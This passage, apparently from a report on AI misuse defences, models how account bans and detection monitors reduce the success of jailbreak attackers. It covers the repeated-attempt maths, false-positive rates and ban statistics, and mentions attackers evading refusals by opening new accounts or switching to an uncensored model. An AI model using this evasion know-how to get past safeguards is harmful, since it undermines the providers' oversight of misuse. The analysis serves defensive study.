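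To see how much bans could help, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability d. The chance S of succeeding before a ban satisfies

S = s + (1 − s) × (1 − d) × S

which gives S = s / (s + (1 − s) × d). If s is 1% and there are no bans, a patient attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If one failed attempt in ten leads to a ban, the chance falls to 9.2%. An attacker who can open ten accounts gets back up to 62%, so the benefit depends heavily on how hard it is to return.

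Detection also has to avoid punishing honest users. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and a monitor catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest users. Among a million users, it flags 900 attackers and 9,990 honest users, so 92% of the flagged users are innocent. The filter that Sheoran and Hao tried on their medical conversations cut the share of fourth replies that were unsafe from 78.8% to 26.6%, but it also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. These false alarms are a good reason to respond to a first flag with stricter refusals or a closer check, and to save bans for stronger evidence.

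Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026 it reported 11.4 million bans, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in that last period and won 42,000.

The increase in bans doesn't show that q rose, because the totals also include people who broke other terms of service or connected from unsupported countries. Better detection would also raise the number of bans even if the share of attackers stayed the same. The reports don't give the number of users, so we can't calculate a ban rate.

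A ban also doesn't stop a person from continuing elsewhere. One attacker in the Talos logs abandoned a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one. The refusal lowered the first company's failure rate but didn't prevent the harm. An account also may not correspond to one person. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes an attacker who copied complete installations of both agents, including their session histories, onto servers the attacker didn't fully control.

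Bans can even raise a. If a company quickly removes clumsy attackers and misses skilled ones, a larger share of the remaining attacks will succeed, although there are fewer successes in total. The product q × a is therefore a better measure of account-level defences than a alone.

A single-turn test measures neither *q* nor *a*. Every message in it is an attack, so *q* is 100% by design. Its success rate estimates *a* only for attackers who send one message of the tested kind and then leave. The tester also normally sends thousands of such messages without losing the account.
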